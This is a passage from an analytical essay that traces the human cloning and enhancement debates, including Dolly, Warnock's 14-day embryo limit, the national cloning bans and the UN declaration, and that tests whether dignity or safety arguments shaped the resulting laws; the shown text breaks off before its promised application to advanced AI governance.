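# What the human enhancement and cloning debates predicted and missed about governing advanced AI

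## Cloning, enhancement, and how to tell whether an argument changed the law

Between 1997 and about 2010, philosophers, government advisory councils and legislators argued over whether to outlaw human cloning and biological enhancement. The dispute grew rapidly after February 1997, when researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Within a few years, dozens of countries had banned cloning to produce children. Opponents of cloning and enhancement argued mainly that the techniques offended human dignity and that society should not take serious risks that no one yet understood.

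Both arguments have since returned in disputes over advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. How much they are likely to influence AI law depends partly on how much they influenced cloning law. That earlier influence is hard to establish because cloning was also plainly unsafe. A legislator who voted for a ban in 1998 may have cared about dignity, caution, or just how often cloning had failed in sheep.

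### The techniques

The cloning method at issue is somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than an egg or sperm. Researchers take an unfertilised egg and remove its nucleus, which holds nearly all of the cell's DNA. They then place a somatic cell from the animal to be copied against the emptied egg and fuse the two, usually with a pulse of electricity. The egg now has a full set of chromosomes from one donor, whereas fertilisation would have given it half a set from each of two parents. The pulse also starts the egg dividing, and material in the egg resets the donor's DNA so that genes that were inactive in, say, an udder cell can work again. If all goes well, the egg develops into a blastocyst, a hollow ball of about a hundred cells, after five or six days.

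The copy is not quite exact, because the egg contributes a little DNA from outside its nucleus. The method was very inefficient at first. The Roslin team fused 277 eggs to get 29 embryos and one live lamb.

Reproductive and research cloning use the same procedure up to the blastocyst stage. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then transfer the embryo to a womb to produce a child who is a near-exact genetic copy of an existing or earlier person. Nobody has verifiably done this. In research cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory for study or for stem cells, and then destroy it.

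Neither kind of cloning is meant to alter the donor's genes. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. In embryo selection, a clinic makes several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), tests one or a few cells from each, and transfers the embryo it prefers without altering its genes. In December 1989 Lord Mackay, then Lord Chancellor, described the technique to the House of Lords as a way for parents to avoid passing on serious genetic disease without facing an abortion, and he also passed on the fear that it would make sex selection normal (Hansard 1989, the official record of the UK Parliament). Selection is a weaker tool than editing because it can only pick among the combinations of genes that the parents happen to produce.

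Drugs work on a person who already exists, and the person's descendants do not inherit the effect. The usual example is a healthy student who takes a stimulant meant for attention disorders so they can study longer.

That student is also an example of enhancement, which is the use of medicine or genetics to raise human capacities above a healthy level instead of treating illness. Enhancement is defined by its purpose, which several techniques can serve. Editing an embryo to remove the mutation behind cystic fibrosis is treatment or prevention, while editing one to add height would be enhancement. Plain cloning is neither, since the copy has no greater capacities than the original. Participants in the debates often confused these categories, but a statute has to specify what it covers, and a ban on one technique can leave people free to pursue the same purpose with another.

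### Two senses of dignity, two strengths of precaution

"Dignity" covered two ideas that often conflict. The legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword called them dignity as empowerment and dignity as constraint in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001). On the empowerment view, human worth grounds each person's rights and choices, and so protects consent. For example, a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion even if she will die without it. On the constraint view, human worth forbids some acts even when everyone involved consents. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on a nightclub contest in which customers threw a man with dwarfism. The man wanted the work and fought the ban, but the court held that the contest offended human dignity.

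The two views conflict over a couple who want a cloned child, because one tends to protect their choice and the other can forbid it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* makes the general point that the concept sometimes leads to strict prohibitions and sometimes empowers the individual. So the word "dignity" in a treaty or statute does not settle much until one knows which sense its drafters meant.

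The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved the harm. The governments that signed the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment adopted a weak form of it. They agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government following the weak form still needs some reason to fear harm and must weigh the cost of acting. In the strong form, the developer must prove safety first, and the activity waits until then. New medicines are licensed roughly this way, since a company may not sell a drug until its trials have satisfied the regulator.

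Precaution therefore suits a moratorium, a halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met, because new evidence can remove the reason for the halt. An objection from dignity as constraint, if sound, has no such end point, because it applies equally to a technique that works perfectly.

### Asilomar and Warnock

The people who argued about cloning had two earlier models of scientific restraint to hand, and the two differ on exactly this point.

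In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew, for example, whether a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could infect people. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work. They matched containment to the estimated risk, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and continued to defer the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience accumulated without the feared accidents. The organisers had limited the meeting to biological hazards and left out the ethics of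 altering human genes.

The British model began with a moral question. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first IVF baby, the government appointed a committee of doctors, scientists, theologians and lay people under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The foreword to its 1984 report, which a health minister read to the Lords (Hansard, 1984), acknowledged wide moral disagreement but held that people want some limits: "There must be some barriers that are not to be crossed." The committee recommended that a statutory body license all research on human embryos, project by project, and that it be a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

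In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) gave an unusually frank account of why the committee chose 14 days. It first set aside the questions that most witnesses wanted it to answer. Asking when life begins settles nothing, she argued, because eggs and sperm are also alive and human. Asking whether the embryo has rights or is a person amounts to asking how people ought to treat it, though it looks like a question of fact. The committee therefore had to decide how to weigh damage to the embryo against benefit to others. Robert Edwards, a pioneer of IVF, argued on utilitarian grounds that the research is right because the embryo feels no pain and the benefits are large. Warnock did not accept pain as the criterion, because it would let a scientist keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which she thought no one would tolerate.

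The committee accepted, partly on utilitarian grounds, that the benefits were great enough to permit some research. But the judgment that research should stop at 14 days was, in Warnock's words, "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive". The limit was tied to the appearance, at about that time, of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks out the axis of the future body. Before the streak appears, nobody can tell which cells will form the fetus and which the placenta, and the embryo can still split into twins. A minority of the committee supported the licensing body but would not agree that an embryo was morally insignificant at any age, arguing that it is potentially a person and the law should protect it as one. Warnock replied that the same could be said of an egg, which also becomes a person under certain conditions.

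The choice of a number had a political reason. In BioNews' 2018 *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule*, Warnock credited the limit with getting the law through Parliament and doubted that a description of a developmental stage would have worked, saying that "everybody can count up to 14".

### A test of influence

Asilomar and Warnock both produced rules, and in both cases people gave reasons. To say which reasons did the work, one needs something more than a list of speeches. The test applied from here on has four parts. An argument shaped a rule to the extent that:

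1. the legal text states the argument;
2. the rule's sponsors relied on it;
3. the rule forbids something that a safety-only rule would allow;
4. the rule survives when the safety worry weakens.

The wording "to the extent that" matters because influence comes in degrees, and a rule may meet one condition and miss another. A rule's text and sponsors are easy to identify, but they are weaker evidence of influence than what the rule forbids and whether it lasts, because drafters borrow solemn words and politicians offer whatever reasons will win votes. In 1997, concerns about dignity and safety were both reasons not to clone a child, so a ban alone could not show which concern had persuaded anyone. A rule's content helps show which concern mattered only when the two would lead to different rules.

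Precaution needs a slightly different test because it is itself an argument about safety. A precautionary rule should be compared with one that restricts only demonstrated harm. Survival also counts the other way, because a precautionary rule should loosen as reassuring evidence comes in, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did. If it doesn't loosen, something other than precaution is probably keeping it in place.

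### The test applied to the 14-day limit

Parliament adopted Warnock's limit in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. Section 3 bars any licence for keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, which it takes to happen no later than the end of 14 days from the mixing of the gametes, not counting time in storage. Petitioners from Kent had told the Commons in November 1984 that they welcomed the committee's view of the embryo's status as "a matter of fundamental principle which should be enshrined in legislation" (Hansard, 1984). Section 3 neither defines that status nor gives a reason for the limit. But a statute would be unlikely to mention the primitive streak unless somebody thought it mattered morally, so the argument did slightly affect the text.

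The sponsors' reasons are much clearer, although the government had no official argument because it was neutral on embryo research and gave both Houses a free vote. The ministers who presented the bill still explained the limit by the embryo's development. Lord Mackay told the Lords that before 14 days it is not clear which cells will become the fetus. According to Hansard, Kenneth Clarke, the Health Secretary, told the Commons in April 1990 that the question was "essentially an ethical matter" and that the answer depended on whether the embryo before the primitive streak is enough of a human being for the law to protect it. He thought it was not, but that it still deserved respect. The Commons then rejected a ban on embryo research by 366 votes to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a record by the Christian Institute, a campaign group.

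The 14-day limit easily passes the test of what a rule forbids, because it forbids research that a safety-only rule would allow. Suppose a couple donate a spare embryo and a licensed laboratory studies it until day 15, then destroys it. No patient is at risk and no child will result. A safety-only rule would forbid transferring that embryo to a womb but would allow the extra day of study. The research certainly harms the embryo, but the limit does not save it, since the researcher may destroy it on day 13 and must stop keeping it at day 14. The limit marks a point past which human material is not available for use, whatever the donors say. The Act also requires the donors' consent, which is dignity as empowerment in practice. The 14-day limit overrides that consent, so it has the form of dignity as constraint, even though Warnock herself spoke of sentiment.

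Survival is the difficult part of this case because there was never much of a safety worry to weaken. A technical barrier weakened instead. When Parliament set the limit, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond five or six days, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). For a quarter of a century the limit forbade something no one could do. In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University reported growing embryos to about the limit, and the law began to restrict research.

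Pressure to extend the limit followed, though not at once. A Nuffield workshop found no reason to expect rapid progress from longer culture, and the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* (2017) quotes the council's former chair as doubting that Parliament would change the law without a clearer scientific case. By 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the Act created, was recommending an extension to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) proposed a maximum of 30 days. That would let researchers study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes and how organs first form. The council expects benefits such as better IVF and fewer miscarriages.

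In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts that the limit was ever a moral constraint, since it restricted almost nothing when Parliament adopted it. She suggests it may have been a pragmatic way to signal to the public that some things were off limits to scientists. She also notes that the scientists who promise benefits from extending the limit have the most to gain from an extension.

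Her doubt seems right about the first 26 years. Obeying the limit required no sacrifice then, so compliance in those years is very weak evidence of the strength of the argument behind it. It does not follow that the argument was a pretence. Since 2016 the limit has restricted research, and researchers have kept to it for a decade. But the consensus on the number has broken down. Warnock had based the number on shared sentiment, which can change. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people that the Nuffield briefing cites, 48% favoured an extension to 28 days and 19% wanted to keep the limit where it was.

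Opponents of embryo research can fairly say they predicted this. Lord Mackay reported their warning in 1989 that 14 days "could be just the beginning". The anti-abortion group Right To Life UK called the new proposal "macabre and deeply inhumane", according to pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026). But the council's proposal would keep a fixed limit in law and require each team to justify its own limit, equal or shorter, as an enforceable condition of its licence. The idea that there must be some barrier has so far lasted longer than agreement on where to put it. Warnock, who died in 2019, had hoped the limit would stay at 14 days, and Parliament has not yet changed it.

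## Human cloning, 1997 to 2005: from Dolly to national bans and a divided United Nations

When the Roslin team announced Dolly, Britain already had a regulator for embryo research and a limit that Parliament had voted on. Most governments had neither and improvised. Italy's health minister, Rosy Bindi, banned cloning experiments on people and animals by emergency order on 5 March 1997. President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of scientists and non-scientists, ninety days to report, and on 4 March he barred federal funding for human cloning research, though the government was not funding any.

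Daar's *The Prospect of Human Cloning* cites a Gallup poll taken the day after the news, in which 88% of American adults called human cloning morally wrong and 6% called it acceptable. Despite this opposition, Congress has never passed a ban, for reasons that have little to do with cloned children, whom almost nobody in Congress wanted.

### Why safety came first

People remembered Dolly's success rate of one lamb from 277 fused eggs. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) report in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* that they transferred the surviving embryos to 13 ewes, only one of which became pregnant. The losses later in pregnancy were more alarming for anyone considering the procedure in women. The team had also cloned lambs from fetal and embryonic cells, and across all three groups the ewes lost 62% of the fetuses, compared with about 6% after natural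 mating. One of the eight lambs born alive died within minutes.

*Ethical Considerations*, a chapter of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's June 1997 report, called safety the one objection on which "almost everyone can agree". Doctors can usually justify a risky new treatment by the needs of a patient who is already ill, but in cloning no patient exists until the doctor creates one. The commission therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to clone a human, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does.

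The law professor John Robertson told the commission that even a risky attempt would benefit the child, who would not otherwise exist. The commission answered that this reasoning would excuse almost any suffering if the child would otherwise never have been conceived. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who had posed the underlying puzzle, also rejected Robertson's conclusion. He held that people who could have a different child without the burden have a strong moral reason to do so. Another complaint was inconsistency, since the law already lets couples conceive when they know the child may well inherit a serious disease. The obvious reply is that leaving a couple alone is different from allowing a clinic to run an experiment.

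Agreement on safety supported only a temporary ban. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Recommendations of the Commission* called cloning a child morally unacceptable "at this time" and asked Congress for a ban that would expire after three to five years unless renewed. The commissioners could not agree on whether safe cloning would be wrong, and asked for more public discussion.

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago who had written against human cloning since 1967, thought this showed a lack of courage. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) complained that the commission would have "not one agreed-upon reason to object" once the technique became safe. RAFI (now the ETC Group), a campaign group that distrusted the biotechnology industry, made nearly the same complaint.

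Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, overstated the commission's report. He said the commission had unanimously concluded that cloning a person was "unacceptably dangerous to the child and morally unacceptable to our society". The commissioners had judged cloning morally unacceptable because it was dangerous, but Clinton presented these as two separate findings and, in that sentence, left out the words "at this time". His draft bill followed the report more closely. In a copy in the files of the Domestic Policy Council, the bill has the commission report after four and a half years on whether to continue the ban.

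Five years later another presidential panel tried to make the safety objection permanent. President Bush had set up the President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Kass, and its report *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) argued that better technique would not remove the problem. Some child would have to be the first clone, and the council saw no ethical way to run the experiments that would make cloning less dangerous. If that is right, even a rule based only on safety would last indefinitely. But applied strictly, the argument would also have ruled out the first IVF pregnancy, since nobody could prove beforehand that it was safe. The argument is strong because of the poor results in animals, and it would be much weaker if cloned apes were routinely born healthy.

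### The case against a safe clone

Kass wanted an objection to cloning that would still hold if the technique worked, and he began with disgust. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept things that once repelled them, but he thought it sometimes expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He gave the example of incest between father and daughter. Few people could give a justification equal to their horror at it, and someone who blamed only the genetic risk of inbreeding would seem to have missed what is wrong with it. Kass put cloning in the same class and concluded that those who would permit it must show that the common reaction is only timidity or superstition.

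It is hard to know which kinds of disgust belong in that class. Horror at incest is very old, it persists among people who know the facts, and one can point to daughters whom incest has harmed. Much of the disgust at cloning in 1997 was about armies of identical soldiers, a fear the commission traced to gross misunderstandings of biology. Many people had earlier recoiled from IVF too. Disgust can still be evidence, but these cases are a reason to ask what people are reacting to, as Kass did for most of his article.

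One of his answers concerned identity, because a cloned child would be "saddled with a genotype that has already lived". The philosopher Hans Jonas had made a version of this argument in the 1970s. Ordinary identical twins start life together, and neither knows what the other will do with their shared genes. A clone is a twin born later, who can see how the earlier twin lived and may feel that someone else has already lived her life. Joel Feinberg, who was not writing about cloning, had argued that a child has a right to an open future, meaning that adults must not close off her options before she can choose among them.

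The commission found the same weakness in both arguments. The later twin's future is not in fact settled, so she is harmed only if she falsely believes that it is. She might not believe this, and others could show her that it was false.

John Harris, a philosopher at the University of Manchester and the best-known defender of cloning, used Lenin to make the same point. Harris (2000) observes in *Clones, Genes, and Reproductive Autonomy* that Lenin's body is in Moscow and someone could presumably copy his genome, but no one could recreate his parents or pre-revolutionary Russia. Harris also disputed the European Parliament's 1997 declaration that each individual has a right to his or her own genetic identity. He imagined a drug that saves pregnant women from a fatal disease, with the sole side effect of splitting the embryo into twins. If that right existed, the drug would violate it, and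 so would every natural case of identical twinning.

Kass had a good reply to arguments like these. Defenders of cloning insisted that nobody should be cloned without consent. But if a clone of Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson, Kass asked, why could Gibson object? People have no claim over their fallen hair. Insisting on consent looks like an admission that genes have something to do with who a person is. Defenders could answer that a man might want a say in whether he acquires a close genetic relative without thinking that the relative would be him. Still, Kass was surely right that someone who clones a basketball star hopes the clone will be good at basketball.

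The remaining objection is a prediction about parents. It is plausible for the couple who order a copy of a champion, but much less so for an infertile couple who clone one of themselves because they have no other way to have a related child. No one can test the prediction without cloned children to study. It seems a better reason for restricting who may clone whom than for a blanket criminal ban.

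Kass's other main objection did not depend on predictions and was a nearly pure case of dignity as constraint. He argued that in sexual reproduction a child comes from what its parents are, while in cloning it comes from what they intend. Because a maker stands above the thing made, cloning would violate equality even if the child were healthy and loved and everyone involved had agreed.

The commission noted that parents already shape their children through screening, donor sperm and schooling, and it thought people were alarmed by how completely cloning would let parents control one thing, the genome. Kass said that IVF and embryo testing had begun the turn towards manufacturing children. He drew the line at cloning and challenged his opponents to say where they would draw theirs. Cloning is an odd place to draw it, because a parent who clones picks a whole genome but designs nothing in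 it.

Others expressed the worry about manufacture through Kant's rule that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Axel Kahn, a molecular biologist who helped to draft the French ethics committee's report on cloning, cited the rule to oppose creating clones solely as a source of cells. Harris objected that the rule as Kahn had stated it would outlaw blood transfusion, since the patient uses an unknown donor entirely as a means. Kahn answered that Kant forbids using someone *exclusively* as a means. Harris accepted the correction but argued that it left little of Kahn's objection. People have always had children to get an heir, and no one can establish that this was ever their only motive. An embryo used for its cells is only a means, but the rule protects it only if it counts as a person, and people disagreed about that. Harris was right about this, and legislators were stuck on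 the same question for the next several years.

He also argued, following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that respecting dignity means letting people settle the deepest questions about their own lives by their own consciences, including those about having children. On this view of dignity as empowerment, a ban on cloning might itself offend human dignity.

### Early bans and the reasons given for them

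Harris thought the official statements of 1997 were "thin on argument and rationale". Interviewed by Swain (1998) for *Yes, it's OK to clone*, he blamed the lawmakers' "gut reactions and prejudices". The World Health Organization had condemned cloning for violating human dignity and the security of human genetic material, without explaining how it violated either. The European Parliament's case was stronger than Harris acknowledged, because one of its reasons was that cloning would require experiments on human beings. Harris quoted that reason but argued only against the others.

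On 11 November 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. Article 11 gives reproductive cloning as an example of practices contrary to human dignity that "shall not be permitted", but it gives no reason. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) later repeated the article.

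The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, went further in January 1998 with a protocol to its convention on biomedicine. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, the protocol prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another". Its preamble calls the deliberate creation of genetically identical people contrary to human dignity. The protocol was legally binding on states that ratified it, and nineteen signed on the first day. But the drafters left each state to decide what "human being" meant, so a state could ratify and still allow research cloning. Neither Britain nor Germany signed. Britain found the parent convention too strict about embryo research, while Germany, which had made cloning a human embryo a crime in 1990, found it too lax. *The global governance of human cloning*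 (Langlois, 2017) reports that 23 of the council's 47 members had ratified the protocol by 2017.

Britain acted fastest once a court ruling exposed a gap in its law. The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party, argued in court that an embryo made by nuclear transfer therefore fell outside it. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed, which left reproductive cloning in Britain without legal control. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which became law on 4 December, made it a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. The 2001 Act is a few lines long and gives no reason for the ban. An appeal court soon reversed the ruling, and in 2008 Parliament moved the ban into the 1990 Act.

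Research cloning stayed legal under licence. Earlier in 2001, Parliament had extended the permitted purposes of embryo research to include work on serious disease. Parliament could ban the cloning of babies in nineteen days because it had already debated embryo research in 1990. The existing licensing rules and 14-day limit also covered cloned embryos, so the new Act only had to ban placing them in a womb.

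### How embryos stopped an American ban

The United States had no such settlement, only a restriction on federal funding. Since the mid-1990s Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to its spending bills. The amendment bars federal funds for creating human embryos for research and for research that destroys them, and in 1997 Congress reworded it to cover the method that produced Dolly. It does not apply to privately funded research, so an American company could legally do work that a scientist on a federal grant could not.

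In 1998 researchers isolated stem cells from human embryos for the first time. These cells can develop into any tissue, and cells from an embryo cloned from a patient would carry that patient's genes, so the patient's immune system ought to accept them. Patients and disease charities now supported research cloning. In August 2001 Bush sought a compromise on stem cells. He allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines but not on lines derived later, which ruled out any line from a future cloned embryo. He later vetoed two bills to widen the funding. President Obama widened it in 2009, but the National Institutes of Health still would not fund research on cells from cloned embryos.

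The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, part of a report that argues for a total ban, reviews the cloning bills introduced in Congress. In March 1997 Representative Vernon Ehlers proposed a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for producing a human clone. In early 1998 Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a fine of $1,000,000 for transferring a cloned embryo to a womb. Her bill protected research cloning and would have expired after ten years. Neither proposal reached a vote. On 31 July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 for Representative Dave Weldon's bill, which would have banned creating cloned embryos for any purpose. The House passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on its counterpart. In 2007 the House rejected a bill to ban only reproductive cloning, with 204 votes for and 213 against.

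Nearly everyone who voted on these bills was willing to outlaw cloned babies. But a bill also had to deal with cloned embryos in laboratories, and on that question each side preferred no law to the other side's law. Supporters of research cloning would not give up possible treatments to stop something nobody was doing. Opponents could not accept a ban that covered only transfer to a womb, because a researcher who obeyed it would have to freeze the embryo for good or destroy it. They called such bills "clone-and-kill", and the theologian Gilbert Meilaender said the bills would create "a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". In the Senate, where a contested bill usually needs sixty of the hundred votes, neither side could pass its bill.

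Representative Brian Kerns's 2001 bill tried to avoid this problem by banning cloning only when the person doing it intended to implant the embryo, so the law would not have required anyone to destroy one. The bill did not pass. Intent would have been hard to prove, and the bill would still have allowed research cloning, which many opponents objected to at least as much.

Kass's position shows how the two questions became tied together. In 1998 he saw no objection in principle to cloned research embryos beyond those that applied to any embryo created for research. He opposed them because frozen clones could move between laboratories undetected and somebody would eventually implant one, so he thought prudence required what he called a fence around the law. He also challenged scientists to support an absolute ban on implantation before asking for permission to do the research. By 2001 he was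 telling Congress, in *Preventing a Brave New World*, that a total ban was the "only real hope" of preventing human cloning. That prediction has not come true so far. Researchers in Oregon, which has no law on cloning, produced cloned human embryos and stem cells from them in 2013, and nobody is known to have implanted a cloned embryo.

The President's Council on Bioethics divided along the same line in its July 2002 report. All its members wanted an indefinite federal ban on reproductive cloning, because it threatened the child's identity and family ties as well as being dangerous. On research cloning, ten members recommended a four-year moratorium and seven recommended going ahead under strict regulation. Seven of the ten had favoured a permanent ban but accepted a moratorium to get a majority. The moratorium looked like caution, but most of its supporters had an objection that new evidence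 was unlikely to remove. In the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *To Clone or Not to Clone*, the council's executive director saw little chance of action in the Senate. He explained that a significant minority of senators stood on each side of the research question, and that no cloning bill could move because the issues were linked.

### The same quarrel at the United Nations

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN for a treaty against reproductive cloning. They left out research cloning because they knew governments disagreed about it, but the issue returned to the negotiations almost at once. Some governments feared that a treaty against cloned babies alone would imply approval of cloning embryos for research. By late 2003 there were rival drafts (UN News, 2003). Costa Rica and 44 other countries wanted to ban all human cloning, while Belgium and 13 co-sponsors wanted to ban reproductive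 cloning and let each state ban, suspend or regulate other human cloning. The United States backed Costa Rica's draft, even though it went further than US law (The Washington Times, 2003).

On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the matter for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. The General Assembly cut the delay to one year in December, after Costa Rica found it lacked the votes for its own text. CBS News reported "almost universal support" among the 191 member states for banning the cloning of human beings. A treaty limited to that ban could probably have passed if the states that wanted a total ban had been willing to vote for it.

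In November 2004 the negotiators gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration. The version that reached the Assembly calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case the declaration condemns all cloning, or "to the extent that", in which case it condemns only cloning that offends dignity and each government can decide which cloning does.

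*Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (United Nations, 2005) records how delegates explained their votes on 18 February, when the committee approved the declaration by 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions. It had first rejected, by 55 to 52, Belgium's attempt to rewrite the clause on cloning. Britain voted against the declaration because others could read it as a call for a total ban. Russia voted in favour but hoped that states would still allow research cloning where it did not harm human dignity. Japan and China, both opposed, promised to go on permitting research cloning or controlling it while respecting human dignity. Singapore complained that a ban on reproductive cloning, which everyone wanted, had been "hijacked". Not every vote against the declaration was a vote for research cloning, since Canada and Norway also voted no, although both prohibited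 reproductive and research cloning at home. Norway did so because it saw no merit in a non-binding text.

The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent. Bush, quoted by The Washington Times (2005), said the international community had "spoken clearly". Fewer than half the UN's members had voted for the declaration, and Britain, Belgium and Japan had already said it would not change what they did.

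UNESCO tried again from 2008. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, reports that a working group recommended a binding convention against reproductive cloning in 2008, thought one premature in 2009, and came back to the idea in 2010. Some developing countries without laws of their own wanted a convention, while the American delegation was puzzled to find the idea "back on the table". UNESCO dropped the idea in 2011. The outgoing chair of its bioethics committee said he thought agreement would always be impossible because the dispute was fundamentally about the status of the early embryo, although the proposed ban was on cloned children. By then some committee members also doubted that the worry that a clone's future would be fixed was a strong enough argument. UNESCO's experts called for a ban again in 2015, and governments responded more favourably, but by 2017 nothing practical had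 followed.

Several dozen countries ban reproductive cloning today, though no settled count exists. *The New Atlantis* counted more than thirty that had banned all human cloning by 2005, a figure that excludes countries like Britain, which ban only reproductive cloning. Greely (2020), in *‘A real mystery’*, says that the laws had not changed substantially in two decades and that many countries had never passed a ban. Many of the bans name the technique used for Dolly and might not cover a newer one.

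### What dignity added to safety

The word "dignity" appears in the UNESCO declaration, the European protocol and the UN declaration. But Britain made reproductive cloning a crime without mentioning dignity, so a legislature did not need the word to ban cloned babies. Nor did it settle what a text required. Supporters and opponents of research cloning both voted for clauses about dignity, but they meant different bans. In February 2005 Belgium, which wanted to protect research cloning, persuaded the UN committee to add a reference to Article 11 of the UNESCO declaration, which condemns only *reproductive* cloning as contrary to dignity.

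The sponsors' reasons were just as mixed. In the same debate, France called for an urgent ban on reproductive cloning because of its dangers, and Sweden called for one because cloning violated human dignity. American regulators relied on safety alone. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to research institutions that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, and that it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". The letter had no follow-up, but it was the closest thing the country had to a federal ban.

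The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's proposed ban would have lapsed unless Congress renewed it, which is roughly what a rule based only on safety would look like. The European protocol has no expiry date and no exception for a safe technique, so it would forbid a cloned child even if cloning became as safe as ordinary pregnancy. This is evidence that dignity as constraint shaped the protocol, but it is weaker than it looks, because legislators seldom set expiry dates when they ban things that nobody wants, and anyone who accepts the President's Council's argument about experiments would make a safety rule permanent too.

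The evidence is better for research cloning, where no child is at risk. France, Germany and Canada banned the creation of cloned embryos even for research. Concern for the women who supply the eggs could justify rules on egg collection, but hardly a ban on one use of the eggs. The remaining justifications are the embryo's moral status and Kass's practical argument about preventing cloned births, which doesn't depend on any view of the embryo. Germany's law protects embryos in general, so it plainly rests on their moral status. In other countries, the two justifications are harder to separate.

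It is mostly unknown whether the bans would survive a safe technique, because none exists. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* reports that, as late as 2010, 1 to 3% of cloned animal embryos transferred resulted in live births. In the cattle studies it cites, a median of 44% of clones had defects. Researchers in Shanghai announced two healthy cloned macaques in 2018, which extended the method to a species closer to humans but did not make it safe for humans. Lawmakers would therefore have had little reason to loosen even a purely precautionary ban.

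California is the only place where the question came up on schedule. In 1997 it became the first American state to ban human cloning, with a five-year moratorium to allow time to study the medical, ethical and social implications. The moratorium was due to expire on 1 January 2003, but in September 2002 the state made the ban on reproductive cloning permanent. Cloning was still plainly dangerous then, so the decision is not evidence of what California would have done about a safe method.

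Demand for reproductive cloning has also been missing. Greely finds it puzzling that no one has announced a serious attempt to clone a baby since scientists showed in 2013 that they could clone human embryos, even though many countries would not have stopped such an attempt. Like the 14-day limit before 2016, the bans on reproductive cloning have so far kept almost nobody from doing something they wanted to do, so legislatures have little reason to reopen them.

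## The dignity arguments against enhancement, 2001 to 2010, and the replies

The cloning bans did not cover enhancement. From about 2001, many of the same writers debated whether the law should let parents have cleverer or stronger children and let adults improve themselves with drugs. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) divided them into two camps, a division he admitted was crude. Transhumanists, including Bostrom, held that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. Bioconservatives, among whom he listed Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, wanted to restrict enhancement to protect human nature or dignity.

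Bioconservatives who appealed to dignity could mean any of three things: that some acts degrade a person, even a willing one; that people can have equal rights only if they share a nature; or that nobody should make a child to order, however well the child turns out. In *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) described mice that researchers had given extra copies of a memory-related gene as embryos. The mice learned faster and remembered longer, and their offspring inherited the improvement. Imagining that parents could safely do the same for a daughter helps to distinguish the three arguments. The philosophers were mostly arguing about what would be wrong with enhancement if it worked, but the real prospects were far more modest. The New Atlantis cites a study in which several genes linked to intelligence each made a difference of only about 0.3 of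 an IQ point.

### Equal rights and a shared nature

Fukuyama, a political scientist, was best known for arguing that liberal democracy was probably the end point of political history, because it suited human nature better than its rivals did. A technology that could change human nature therefore threatened his whole theory. Fukuyama (2002), in *Our Posthuman Future*, a talk on his book of the same name, argued roughly as follows:

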